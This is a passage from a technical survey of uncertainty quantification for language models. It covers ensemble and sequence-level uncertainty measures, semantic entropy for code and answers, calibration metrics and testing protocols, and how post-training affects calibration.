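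They trained one transformer for each of two options and averaged over 1,000 simulated problems of 100 rounds. Long continuations reduced regret by up to 60% compared with one-step sampling. They also tried active learning on data where some inputs had noisier labels than others. Using multi-step uncertainty to choose which labels to request reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many labels. One-step uncertainty wastes requests on inputs whose labels are merely noisy.

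The two studies seem to conflict on architecture. Mittal and colleagues found no benefit from forcing the model to ignore the order of its context. An ordinary transformer predicted about 10% better on sequences longer than those in training and used less computation to generate continuations. Ye and Namkoong's large gain may therefore have come mainly from dropping the position information, which alone improved the GPT-2 design considerably.

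Cai and colleagues prove a more general result, that the model's loss in predicting the next outcome controls the regret of Thompson sampling with simulated outcomes. Better prediction over the whole sequence gives a better guarantee on decisions, without an explicit posterior. They apply the method to news recommendation, where the model first estimates an article's appeal from its headline, then reduces the remaining uncertainty through exploration.

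The same method works for tabular data. TabPFN is a transformer trained on synthetic tables to predict a missing value from the other rows. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) points out that such networks return a predictive distribution but no uncertainty about quantities such as its mean. *TabMGP* (2025) obtains that uncertainty by generating further data from TabPFN's one-step predictions.

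However, a model can make good decisions without having learned the exact posterior. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to continue records of choices and rewards produced by Thompson sampling. On bandits with normally distributed rewards, its regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, yet it failed 78 of 80 tests of the martingale property across three kinds of bandit. A related model, trained to predict the best choice and its reward, failed all its tests, and a version redesigned to ignore order also failed in the one setting where it was tried. These failures rule out treating the simulated spread as an exact posterior, but the errors may have been small, because each test used 5,000 continuations, enough to detect very small drifts.

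### When the true source is outside the training mixture

Even a perfect Bayesian sequence model can only infer a source that its training mixture includes. The online note *A Research Question* gives an example with two tokens. One of them appears two thirds of the time in half the training sequences and one third of the time in the other half. In the test sequence it appears half of the time, which matches neither training source.

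Each appearance of the token doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 source, and each absence halves them. After 100 tokens from the true source, the numbers of appearances and absences typically differ by about ten. The odds are then around 1,000 to 1 in favour of one source, though neither is right. The token's frequency will be near 2/3 in every continuation or near 1/3 in every continuation, so the method reports almost no epistemic uncertainty. A few dozen tokens later, the odds may favour the other source just as strongly.

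Exact Bayesian updating is not the best use of these two sources. Predicting from either one gives a loss 0.059 nats per token higher than predicting from the true distribution, while an equal mixture of the two would match the true distribution's loss. But a trained network need not behave like the exact calculation here. Such a sequence becomes less probable under the training distribution as it gets longer, so training hardly determines how the network will continue it. The network's predictions could be better than Bayesian prediction or much worse.

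Ye and Namkoong prove that, under regularity conditions, an exchangeable model's average loss on a long sequence approaches that of the best single θ in its class, with the excess shrinking roughly as (log T)/T for a sequence of length T. A broad training mixture is therefore valuable. If the training sequences had covered every frequency between 0 and 1, a frequency of one half would have caused no difficulty. With a narrow mixture, the model can still converge confidently to the least bad of several wrong answers without violating the guarantee. TabPFN also depends on its training mixture. According to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), its uncertainty reflects the prior that its designers used to generate the synthetic tables.

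Continuations also leave out uncertainty about the mixture itself. *In-context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a sequence model's predictions can capture uncertainty about the parameter behind each sequence, but not about the settings that determine how those parameters vary. With limited training data, different weights could represent different mixtures, but continuations from one set of weights reflect only one of them.

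A posterior over weights covers that gap but measures something different. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained a small transformer to infer a hidden arithmetic rule from examples, and sampled its weights from approximate posteriors. As they put more examples in the prompt, accuracy rose steadily, but the mutual information between sampled models first rose and then fell. This is probably because the sampled models share the same uncertainty about the rule when there are very few examples. Disagreement between the models doesn't measure that shared uncertainty, but continuations from any one of them should. Measuring uncertainty about both the rule and the weights would take several sampled models and many continuations from each.

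## Turning disagreement over tokens into a score for a whole answer

So far, mutual information has measured disagreement between models about one token. Malinin and Gales worked out how to score a whole answer with an ensemble and tested the scores on machine translation and speech recognition.

### Estimating entropy from a few answers

The definition of total uncertainty carries over directly, with a whole answer y in place of the next token:

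H = −Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x)

Here P(y | x) is the probability that the ensemble as a whole assigns to y. The sum runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. The translation models that Malinin and Gales trained have about 10^92 possible sequences of 20 tokens.

The remedy is to sample S answers from the ensemble. Entropy is the average of −ln P(y | x), so the simplest estimate averages that quantity over the samples:

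H ≈ −(1/S) Σ ln P(yˢ | x)

Malinin and Gales call this the joint-sequence estimate. Their alternative uses the chain rule, by which the entropy of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' entropies, each averaged over the possible prefixes (the tokens before it). For each sampled answer, this method adds up the entropy of the full next-token distribution at every position. Both estimates approach the true entropy as the number of sampled answers, S, grows.

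The joint-sequence and chain-rule estimates can differ a lot when there are few samples. Suppose that two equally weighted models choose between tokens "a" and "b". At every step, the first model assigns "a" a probability of 0.9 and the second assigns it 0.1. For two-token answers, the average probability is 0.41 each for "aa" and "bb" and 0.09 each for "ab" and "ba", so the entropy is 1.165 nats. The joint-sequence estimate from one sample is 0.892 if the sample is "aa" and 2.408 if it is "ab". The chain-rule estimate is 1.165 for every answer. The joint-sequence estimate is noisier, but it shows how improbable the sampled answer is, which helps in finding mistakes.

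Long answers usually have higher entropy than short ones because they contain more tokens. To compare answers of different lengths, Malinin and Gales divide each answer's contribution by its number of tokens.

Translation and speech systems usually use beam search rather than random sampling. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial answers at each step and returns a short list of complete ones. Each answer appears on the list once, however probable it is, so Malinin and Gales weight it in proportion to P(y | x)^(1/T). An answer 100 times less probable than another gets 1% of its weight when T = 1 and 63% when T = 10. The resulting entropy estimate is rough because the list leaves out the many improbable answers.

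### Three measures of disagreement

Let P be the ensemble's average distribution over answers and Pₘ the distribution of model m. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the average of ln[p(y)/q(y)] over answers drawn from p. Malinin and Gales compare three measures built from it:

mutual information = average over m of KL(Pₘ ‖ P)

expected pairwise KL divergence = average over m and n of KL(Pₘ ‖ Pₙ)

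reverse mutual information = average over m of KL(P ‖ Pₘ)

The pairwise measure equals the sum of the other two. The values for the a/b example are below, in nats. Pairs are drawn independently, so a model can be paired with itself.

| | One token | Two tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy of the models | 0.325 | 0.650 |
| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0.514 |
| Reverse mutual information | 0.511 | 1.243 |
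| Expected pairwise KL divergence | 0.879 | 1.758 |

For two models, mutual information still cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.693), but the other two measures have no upper limit. Both are infinite for the earlier pair, "always A" and "always B", because each model gives probability zero to everything the other produces.

The measures also differ in what they take to estimate. Mutual information and the pairwise measure average over answers from each individual model, so the direct estimates require decoding with every model separately. Reverse mutual information averages over answers from the ensemble, which ordinary ensemble decoding already produces. One scores each answer with every model and computes

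reverse mutual information ≈ (1/S) Σ [ln P(yˢ | x) − average over m of ln Pₘ(yˢ | x)]

This is the log of the average probability minus the average of the log probabilities. For "aa" it is 1.516, because the models give that answer probabilities of 0.81 and 0.01. For "ab" it is 0, because both give it 0.09. Malinin and Gales introduced the measure for this practical advantage, and *LM-Polygraph* (2023) describes an open-source toolkit that includes it.

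Malinin and Gales also add up token-level mutual information along the ensemble's answers. This sum needs no extra decoding either, but it does not converge to the mutual information of the whole sequence.

They argue that only mutual information splits total uncertainty cleanly into two parts. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) calls this claim an error, and the one-token column shows why. Average entropy plus mutual information is 0.693, the entropy of the average distribution. Average entropy plus the pairwise measure is 1.204, and so is 0.693 plus reverse mutual information. These last two sums are equally clean splits of a different total, the average of −ln of the probability that one randomly chosen model gives to another's output.

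*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) derives all of these measures from two choices: which model makes the prediction and what approximates the unknown true model. In mutual information, a random ensemble member predicts and the ensemble average approximates the true model. In reverse mutual information, the average predicts and any member could be the true model, which suits a system that answers with the whole ensemble.

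### Averaging whole answers or single tokens

An ensemble can assign a probability to an answer in two ways. Whole-answer averaging multiplies each model's token probabilities along the answer and then averages the products. Token averaging averages the models' probabilities at every position and then multiplies the averages:

whole-answer: P(y | x) = (1/M) Σₘ Πₗ Pₘ(yₗ | earlier tokens, x)

token: P(y | x) = Πₗ (1/M) Σₘ Pₘ(yₗ | earlier tokens, x)

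For "aa", whole-answer averaging gives (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and token averaging gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. As in the A/B example, whole-answer averaging is equivalent to updating the models' weights on the prefix. After one "a", the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so a second "a" has probability 0.82, and the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Token averaging keeps both weights at 0.5, so the second "a" still has probability 0.5.

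Updating the weights also changes the summed mutual information. The first token contributes 0.368 nats in both cases. With updated weights, the second contributes only 0.146, because the first token already provides much of the information about which model is generating the answer. The sum is 0.514, exactly the mutual information of the two-token answer. Without updating, the second token contributes another 0.368 and the sum is 0.736, which exceeds 0.693, the maximum possible with two models. Over 100 tokens, the sum without updating would reach 36.8 nats, which would be correct only if a model were drawn afresh for every token.

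This limit makes length normalisation awkward for true mutual information. With two models, a 100-token answer can score at most 0.007 nats per token, however much the models disagree. Dividing by length makes more sense for the sum without updating, the pairwise measure and reverse mutual information, because all three keep growing with length.

Token averaging is less consistent than whole-answer averaging but produced slightly better output. Malinin and Gales measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores word overlap with a human translation. From English to German, a single model scored 28.8, whole-answer averaging 29.9 and token averaging 30.1. In transcripts of noisy audiobook recordings, the share of wrong words was 14.7% for a single model, 12.6% for whole-answer averaging and 11.3% for token averaging.

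They suggest that token averaging suits beam search, which also makes its choices token by token, but say that the cause remains unclear. The updated weights may contribute. In the a/b example, five a's in a row raise the odds between the models to 59,049 to 1. If something similar happens in a real ensemble, one model almost entirely determines the rest of the answer, and the benefit of combining several is lost.

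In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) use token averaging for language models because they consider whole-answer averaging incompatible with token-by-token decoding. This claim is too strong, since the Bayes mixture averages the probabilities of whole answers and is still an autoregressive model.

*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) studies systems that generate several candidate answers and choose the one closest to the others. Token averaging needs every model's probabilities at each step, so it is hard to run on one GPU and does not work with commercial services that return only text. Combining the models at the level of whole answers avoids both problems, but requires M times as many comparisons between candidates for M models.

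### Finding errors and unfamiliar inputs

Malinin and Gales trained ten English-to-German translation models, ten English-to-French ones, and six speech recognition models on 960 hours of audiobooks. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. Most of the improvement in output quality came from the first four to six translation models and the first two or three speech models.

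The researchers first tested whether the scores could find bad outputs. They sorted the outputs by uncertainty, replaced them with human references starting with the most uncertain, and tracked how quickly average quality improved. The rejection ratio is 100% for the best possible order and 0% for a random one. The table shows results with token averaging.

| Score | Clean audiobooks | Noisy audiobooks | Meetings | English–German | English–French |
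|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty, joint-sequence | 65.9 | 71.7 | 66.8 | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| Total uncertainty, token entropies | 61.2 | 68.8 | 57.2 | 28.1 | 25.9 |
| Reverse mutual information, joint-sequence | 61.0 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| Mutual information, summed over tokens | 59.0 | 67.4 | 54.2 | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Total uncertainty scored best throughout. On English–German it reached 45.8, against 28.9 for the best measure of disagreement. That lead depends on the joint-sequence estimate, since total uncertainty computed from token entropies reached only 28.1, no better than disagreement. Token entropies include the probability of words that the translation did not use, and a sentence usually has many acceptable next words. The joint-sequence estimate uses only the words in the output, which are the ones being judged.

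Dividing by length made a large difference. On the meeting recordings, the joint-sequence ratio fell from 66.8 to 26.6 without it.

The results reversed when the task was to spot unfamiliar inputs. The next table gives the AUROC (%) for distinguishing each kind of input from ordinary English news using the English-to-German models.

| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty, joint-sequence | Total uncertainty, token entropies | Mutual information, summed over tokens | Reverse mutual information, joint-sequence |
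|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobook transcripts | 74.1 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| English in scrambled order | 82.7 | 82.9 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| French | 21.7 | 27.1 | 65.2 | 79.6 |
| German | 34.9 | 40.8 | 76.1 | 89.2 |

On French text, total uncertainty was far worse than guessing. The models copied the French words into the output with high confidence, so total uncertainty was lower for French than for English. The probabilities still differed enough between models for reverse mutual information to reach 79.6.

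Comparing only the text would have missed this. Malinin and Gales also tried a score based on word overlap between the models' separate translations, and its AUROC on French was 46.8. Dividing by length made results worse only on French, where reverse mutual information reached 87.7 without it. This is probably because a long sentence is likely to contain a few words that the models fail to copy, and averaging over the sentence dilutes their disagreement about those words.

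Disagreement can fail in the same way when the copying is stronger. For the English-to-French models, which had about nine times as much training data, reverse mutual information had an AUROC of 67.8 on German input, while summed mutual information had only 38.9. Malinin and Gales conclude that developers need to eliminate the copying itself.

Speech recognition showed no such reversal. Every token-averaged measure detected French speech almost perfectly, and on the other recordings total uncertainty worked about as well as disagreement. Audio carries information about the speaker, the language and the background noise, so the models become noticeably less confident when these change.

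Summed mutual information did much worse with whole-answer averaging, scoring 23.4 on French instead of 65.2. The formula may be partly to blame. Malinin and Gales average the models' distributions using weights updated on the prefix, but average their entropies using the original equal weights. Suppose the updated weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the first model is certain of the next token, and the second is evenly split between that token and another. The entropy of the average distribution is then 0.199 nats, and the average of the entropies is 0.347. The difference is −0.148, but mutual information cannot be negative. Using the updated weights for both averages gives 0.129.

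### Summed token scores for mathematical reasoning

To score a long solution by a language model, TokUR adds small random noise to some of the model's attention weights, which produces several versions of the model without further training. The original model writes the solution, and TokUR uses the noisy versions to compute total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty scores for each token. It then sums each kind of score over the solution.

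On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, the summed epistemic score separated correct from incorrect solutions by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with an AUROC of 82.9%, compared with 76.4% for the best competing method. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the epistemic score reached 78.3%, below the 83.3% of a method called DeepConf.

But splitting the uncertainty into two kinds added almost nothing. On MATH500, the aleatoric score alone reached 82.4%, and the total score reached 82.5%. The results support using summed token uncertainty as a warning sign, but they give little evidence that disagreement between the noisy versions helps. Part of the signal may also come from length, since the sum grows with every token and hard problems tend to need longer solutions.

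### Different wordings of one answer

Every measure so far treats two answers as different if any token differs. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces both "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". If each has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.693 nats, though only the wording is uncertain.

Differences in wording also inflate the measured disagreement between models. Suppose a in the earlier example stands for the first sentence and b for the second. One model produces the first wording nine times in ten, and the other produces the second equally often. The mutual information between the wording and the choice of model is then 0.368 nats. But both models always give Paris as the capital, so the mutual information measured over meanings is zero.

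The same problem affects the translation results. BLEU gives a low score to a good translation that shares few words with the reference, so a confident and correct translation can count against the uncertainty score as a missed error.

The effect is especially large for computer programs, where very different code can do the same thing. Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, sampled programs for contest problems and measured the correlation between uncertainty and the average share of hidden tests the programs passed. A useful score should have a strongly negative correlation. Across seven models, the correlation ranged from −0.43 to +0.27 for entropy over tokens, and from −0.60 to −0.74 for entropy over groups of programs with the same behaviour.

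### Grouping several models' answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, the entropy of one model's answers after grouping them by meaning, removes the effect of wording. To measure disagreement as well, one can pool answers from several models:

1. Sample several answers from each model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A separate language model can judge this for sentences. For programs, Wei and colleagues run both on the same test inputs and check that the outputs match.
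3. For each model, calculate the share of its answers in each group.
4. Apply the entropy decomposition to these shares, with groups in place of tokens.

Comparing finished answers also works for models that split text into tokens differently. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) explains that such models' token probabilities must be mapped to a common form, such as bytes, before they can be compared. Finished answers need no such mapping. In tests by Wei and colleagues, counting answers also worked almost as well as using their probabilities, so the method suits commercial models that return only text.

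Wei and colleagues looked for consistent mistakes. In one problem, a program must read a list backwards until it has collected every number from 1 to k. The language model Qwen3-8B wrote three programs with the same counting error, so its semantic entropy was zero. GLM4-9B made a different error, and pooling the two models' programs revealed the disagreement.

Among easy problems where at least three of six programs were wrong, at least five of the six behaved identically in 49% of problems for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B. With three programs from each model, the share fell to 6%.

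Pooling Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B gave a correlation with correctness of −0.74, compared with −0.67 for Qwen3-8B alone. However, GLM4-9B alone also reached −0.74, so pooling did not improve on the better model. A second pair gives stronger evidence for pooling. The correlation was −0.60 for gpt-oss-20B alone, −0.67 for Qwen3-Coder-30B alone, and −0.71 for the two together. Pairs from the same family gained less, and pairing gpt-oss-120B with a smaller model from its family brought no gain.

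The improvement was larger when the scores were used to decide which programs to accept. With a threshold that let through 5% of the wrong programs, semantic entropy from Qwen3-8B let through 40% of the correct ones, while the pooled score let through 72%.

*CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to question answering. Its score adds the models' average semantic entropy to their average divergence from the pooled distribution. With equal weights, this sum is the entropy of the pooled distribution, which Wei and colleagues also use. On 200 trivia questions with three models, the score's AUROC was 0.77, against 0.69 for average semantic entropy alone. But rejecting the most uncertain fifth of answers raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 39.4% with either score.

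The grouping step can go wrong. Wei and colleagues found a much stronger correlation when they ran the programs than when they used a language model to judge the programs' similarity. Strict groups also lose finer differences in meaning. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* points out that a yes-or-no test of equivalence ignores the differences in degree between "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" temperatures.

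Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, score the similarity of every pair of answers from 0 to 1 instead of sorting answers into groups. For the model whose answer a user will read, the aleatoric part is 1 minus the average similarity among its own answers. Total uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of other models. The epistemic part is total uncertainty minus the aleatoric part.

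Unlike mutual information, this difference can be negative. Suppose one model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, while the others are always right. With a similarity of 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, the aleatoric part is 0.48 and the total is 0.40, so the epistemic part is −0.08. The score is therefore better for ranking answers than for measuring how much knowledge is missing.

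Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five. Adding the epistemic part improved the detection of wrong answers. It helped most where the model's own answers were very consistent, and in tasks with a single correct answer.

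Models from different developers are not samples from a posterior, because they learned from different data and were then trained further in different ways. Hamidieh and colleagues argue that this variety is useful, since slightly altered copies of one model would agree too often. They weight the models equally because the models have similar accuracy. If one model were much weaker, its mistakes would raise the uncertainty of answers that the stronger models got right.

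## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates are right

The adapter studies mostly reported calibration error, while Malinin and Gales measured how well an uncertainty score detected bad translations and unfamiliar inputs. These measures can disagree about the same method, so a test needs more than one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the standard measures all require a confidence for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was right.

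### Five measures applied to twenty answers

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It gives ten answers with confidence 0.9 and gets seven right, and it gives the other ten with confidence 0.6 and gets six right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin b by its share of the N answers:

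ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The gap is 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Log loss, the measure used in training, is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats for a right answer at confidence 0.9 and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats for a wrong one. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

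AUROC here measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, with ties counting as half. A risk-coverage curve plots the model's error rate on the questions it answers (risk) against the share of questions it answers (coverage) as the confidence threshold for answering varies. At full coverage the risk is 35%, and it falls to 30% if the model keeps only the ten answers with confidence 0.9. An accuracy-rejection curve shows the same information by plotting accuracy against the share of questions rejected.

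The table compares this model with two alternatives. One gives every answer the overall success rate of 0.65, and the other lowers 0.9 to the correct 0.7.

| | Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | Base rate: always 0.65 | Corrected: 0.7 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss (nats) | 0.719 | 0.647 | 0.642 |
| Brier score | 0.245 | 0.228 | 0.225 |
| AUROC | 0.555 | 0.5 | 0.555 |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 30% | 35% | 30% |

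The base-rate model has a perfect ECE, although its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Both rank the corrected model first, but only narrowly, because its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Murphy's 1973 decomposition splits the Brier score of 0.245 into 0.2275 for the base rate, plus 0.02 for miscalibration, minus only 0.0025 for separating easier questions from harder ones.

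Each measure has a weakness. ECE depends on the bins. If eight of the answers at 0.6 had been right, two bins would give an ECE of 0.20, but a single wide bin would give 0, because overconfidence in one group would cancel underconfidence in the other. Small samples also push ECE upwards. Log loss can depend heavily on one confident mistake, since an outcome with a stated probability of one in a million adds 13.8 nats to the total. The Brier score has the opposite weakness, because it is almost the same for a wrong answer at 0.99 as for one at 0.9999.

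AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so the original and corrected models get the same AUROC. It can also be high for a score that only tracks answer length. Risk-coverage curves don't account for the downside of abstaining. With free text, every measure depends on deciding which answers count as correct, which is hard when an answer is partly correct.

### Temperature scaling as the baseline

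A posterior is worth computing only if it beats a correction that takes little computation. The usual correction is temperature scaling, the baseline from the adapter studies, which divides the logits by a number T chosen to give the lowest log loss on held-out examples. With T = 2, a lead of 3 logits between two options shrinks to 1.5, and the probability of the leading option falls from 95% to 82%.

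Temperature scaling keeps the option with the highest logit the highest, so it cannot change accuracy. With only two options, it also preserves the order of confidence across questions, and therefore AUROC. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest and often the most effective method, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still ranks it that way among corrections applied after training.

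Temperature scaling applies the same T to every input, so it cannot correct both overconfidence about law and underconfidence about arithmetic in one model. A fair comparison should test such mixed cases and unfamiliar questions, because a posterior could do better on both.

### Why good calibration does not validate a posterior

The base-rate model shows that calibration does not require knowledge. A calibrated model can also have the wrong kind of uncertainty. The A/B example had two posteriors, the fair coin and the equal mixture of "always A" and "always B". If each predicts one token without seeing any others, both have a log loss of 0.693 nats whichever token occurs, and every measure above gives them the same result.

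The log losses differ when ten tokens are scored together. Ten As have probability 1/1024 under the fair coin and 1/2 under the mixture, so the losses are 6.93 and 0.69 nats. If the source is a fair coin, it will almost always produce both letters within ten tokens, and the mixture will have infinite loss while the fair coin's loss remains 6.93. The posterior that matches the source therefore almost always has the lower joint log loss.

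For M equally weighted models and outcomes y₁ to y_τ at inputs x₁ to x_τ, it is

joint log loss = −ln [(1/M) Σₘ Pₘ(y₁ | x₁) × … × Pₘ(y_τ | x_τ)]

As in whole-answer averaging, the multiplication comes before the average.

The log loss of an autoregressive model over one document is a joint log loss, because each prediction is conditioned on the earlier tokens. But it does not test joint predictions across separate prompts. Suppose a system answers ten questions about the same drug and has a 10% chance of error on each. The chance that all ten answers are wrong is one in ten billion if the errors are independent, but one in ten if all the answers depend on one fact that the model may have learned wrongly. Calibration on single questions is the same in both cases, so the adapter comparisons, which scored only single questions, could not detect the difference.

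Wen and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward a decision loses when it is based on an approximate joint prediction instead of the exact one. Let d be the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact joint prediction to the approximate one. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the predicted outcomes, the decision loses at most √(2d) on average. For example, if d is 0.02 nats, the average lost reward is at most 0.2. As the number of outcomes grows, d approaches the error in the posterior over sources, under some technical conditions. Computing d requires the exact posterior, but joint log loss differs from d by the same amount for every method, so it ranks methods in the same order as d.

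Low loss on single predictions does not guarantee good decisions. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) construct a decision problem in which a model with low single-prediction loss chooses no better than at random. They also tested an image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, after adding a small network called an epinet. The epinet's output varies with a random input, so each draw gives a different predictor. Adding it hardly changed the classification error or the single-prediction loss, but the classifier then had a lower joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters in total than two networks from that ensemble.

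Joint predictions are hard to test on random pairs of photographs, which usually have so little in common that learning the label of one barely changes the prediction for the other. The joint prediction is then close to the product of the single ones. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) solves this by drawing random pairs of inputs and testing many labels on each pair. After tuning, the methods it compares performed about equally well on single predictions but clearly differed on joint ones. All these results come from classifiers, and language models still need a comparable test with groups of prompts that depend on the same unknown fact.

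### A test protocol

A sound comparison between a posterior and a point estimate could run as follows.

1. Divide the data into training, tuning and test sets. Use the tuning set to choose the temperature, the prior and any noise level, and give every method the same tuning effort.
2. Fix the thresholds for answering or abstaining before opening the test set. The best threshold found afterwards partly fits the accidents of that test.
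3. Test on data that move away from the training data in steps, and report each step separately. For a medical system these might be new patients at the same hospital, patients at another hospital, and notes in another language. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made an early large comparison of accuracy and calibration under such shifts.
4. Include the point estimate both with and without temperature scaling.
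5. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report the spread.
6. Report accuracy next to ECE, a proper score and a ranking measure. Add joint log loss if decisions depend on several outcomes at once.

Accuracy should be reported alongside calibration error because a method can improve calibration while making the model less accurate. If a change lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% and confidence from 90% to 60%, the calibration error falls to zero, but the model gives twice as many wrong answers.

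Leading developers publish much less than this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 included some.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Pretrained models appear to be well calibrated. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions with suitable prompts. More recently, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to recalibrate 45 pretrained models and lowered their log loss on held-out text by less than 0.34%, so there was almost no miscalibration to remove. Even well-calibrated models can still miss information in the context.

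This calibration extends from tokens to the meaning of whole answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

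Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its training loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering the probability of its top answer in those cases would reduce the loss. Pretraining should find that adjustment if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues proved the link between calibration and this kind of loss reduction, but the claim that pretraining finds the adjustment remains a conjecture.

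According to this explanation, a model should be poorly calibrated when it reasons in writing, because it cannot predict its final answer before working it out. In the experiments, pretrained models that reasoned step by step were indeed poorly calibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident. On school arithmetic, the most common answer was almost always right even though only a weak plurality of the samples gave it.

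Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, does more damage. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran the tuned versions with both plain prompts and the chat format users normally see. Averaging their results over the six models gives these figures.

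| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| ECE | 6.2% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Brier score | 0.153 | 0.217 | 0.232 |

Accuracy rose by almost 5 points, but the Brier score still got worse, so the extra right answers did not make up for the overconfidence. Calibration worsened much more in some models than in others. ECE rose from 5.7% to 10.9% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but from 6.2% to 42.1% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Gemma answered 58.1% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy and ECE add up to about 100%, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer.

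Calibration depends on the type of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was clearly miscalibrated. Imitation training still uses log loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, while preference training does not.

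Rewarding only correct answers has a similar effect. Suppose a model answers X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, and these are also the chances that each is right. The model will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always answers X, it will be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of answering X towards 100%, although the chance that X is right is still 60%.

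*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this drift in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as it was trained on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The model's average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its accuracy improved, but the part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

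The damage seems avoidable. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after its solution and rewarded the two parts separately, so that the reward for calibration did not change the reasoning. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model, and accuracy improved as much as with ordinary training. Two earlier methods that combined both goals in one reward were 3 to 4 points less accurate. This ECE was measured on the stated confidence, so it does not show that the model's token probabilities also became calibrated.

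### Uncertainty over long agent runs

For an agent that works through many steps, calibrated confidence in each step is not enough to estimate whether the whole task will succeed, because that requires a joint prediction over the steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. If one coin toss makes both steps succeed or both fail, the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the toss instead makes exactly one step succeed, the task never succeeds. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is calibrated in both cases, but multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, which is wrong in both.

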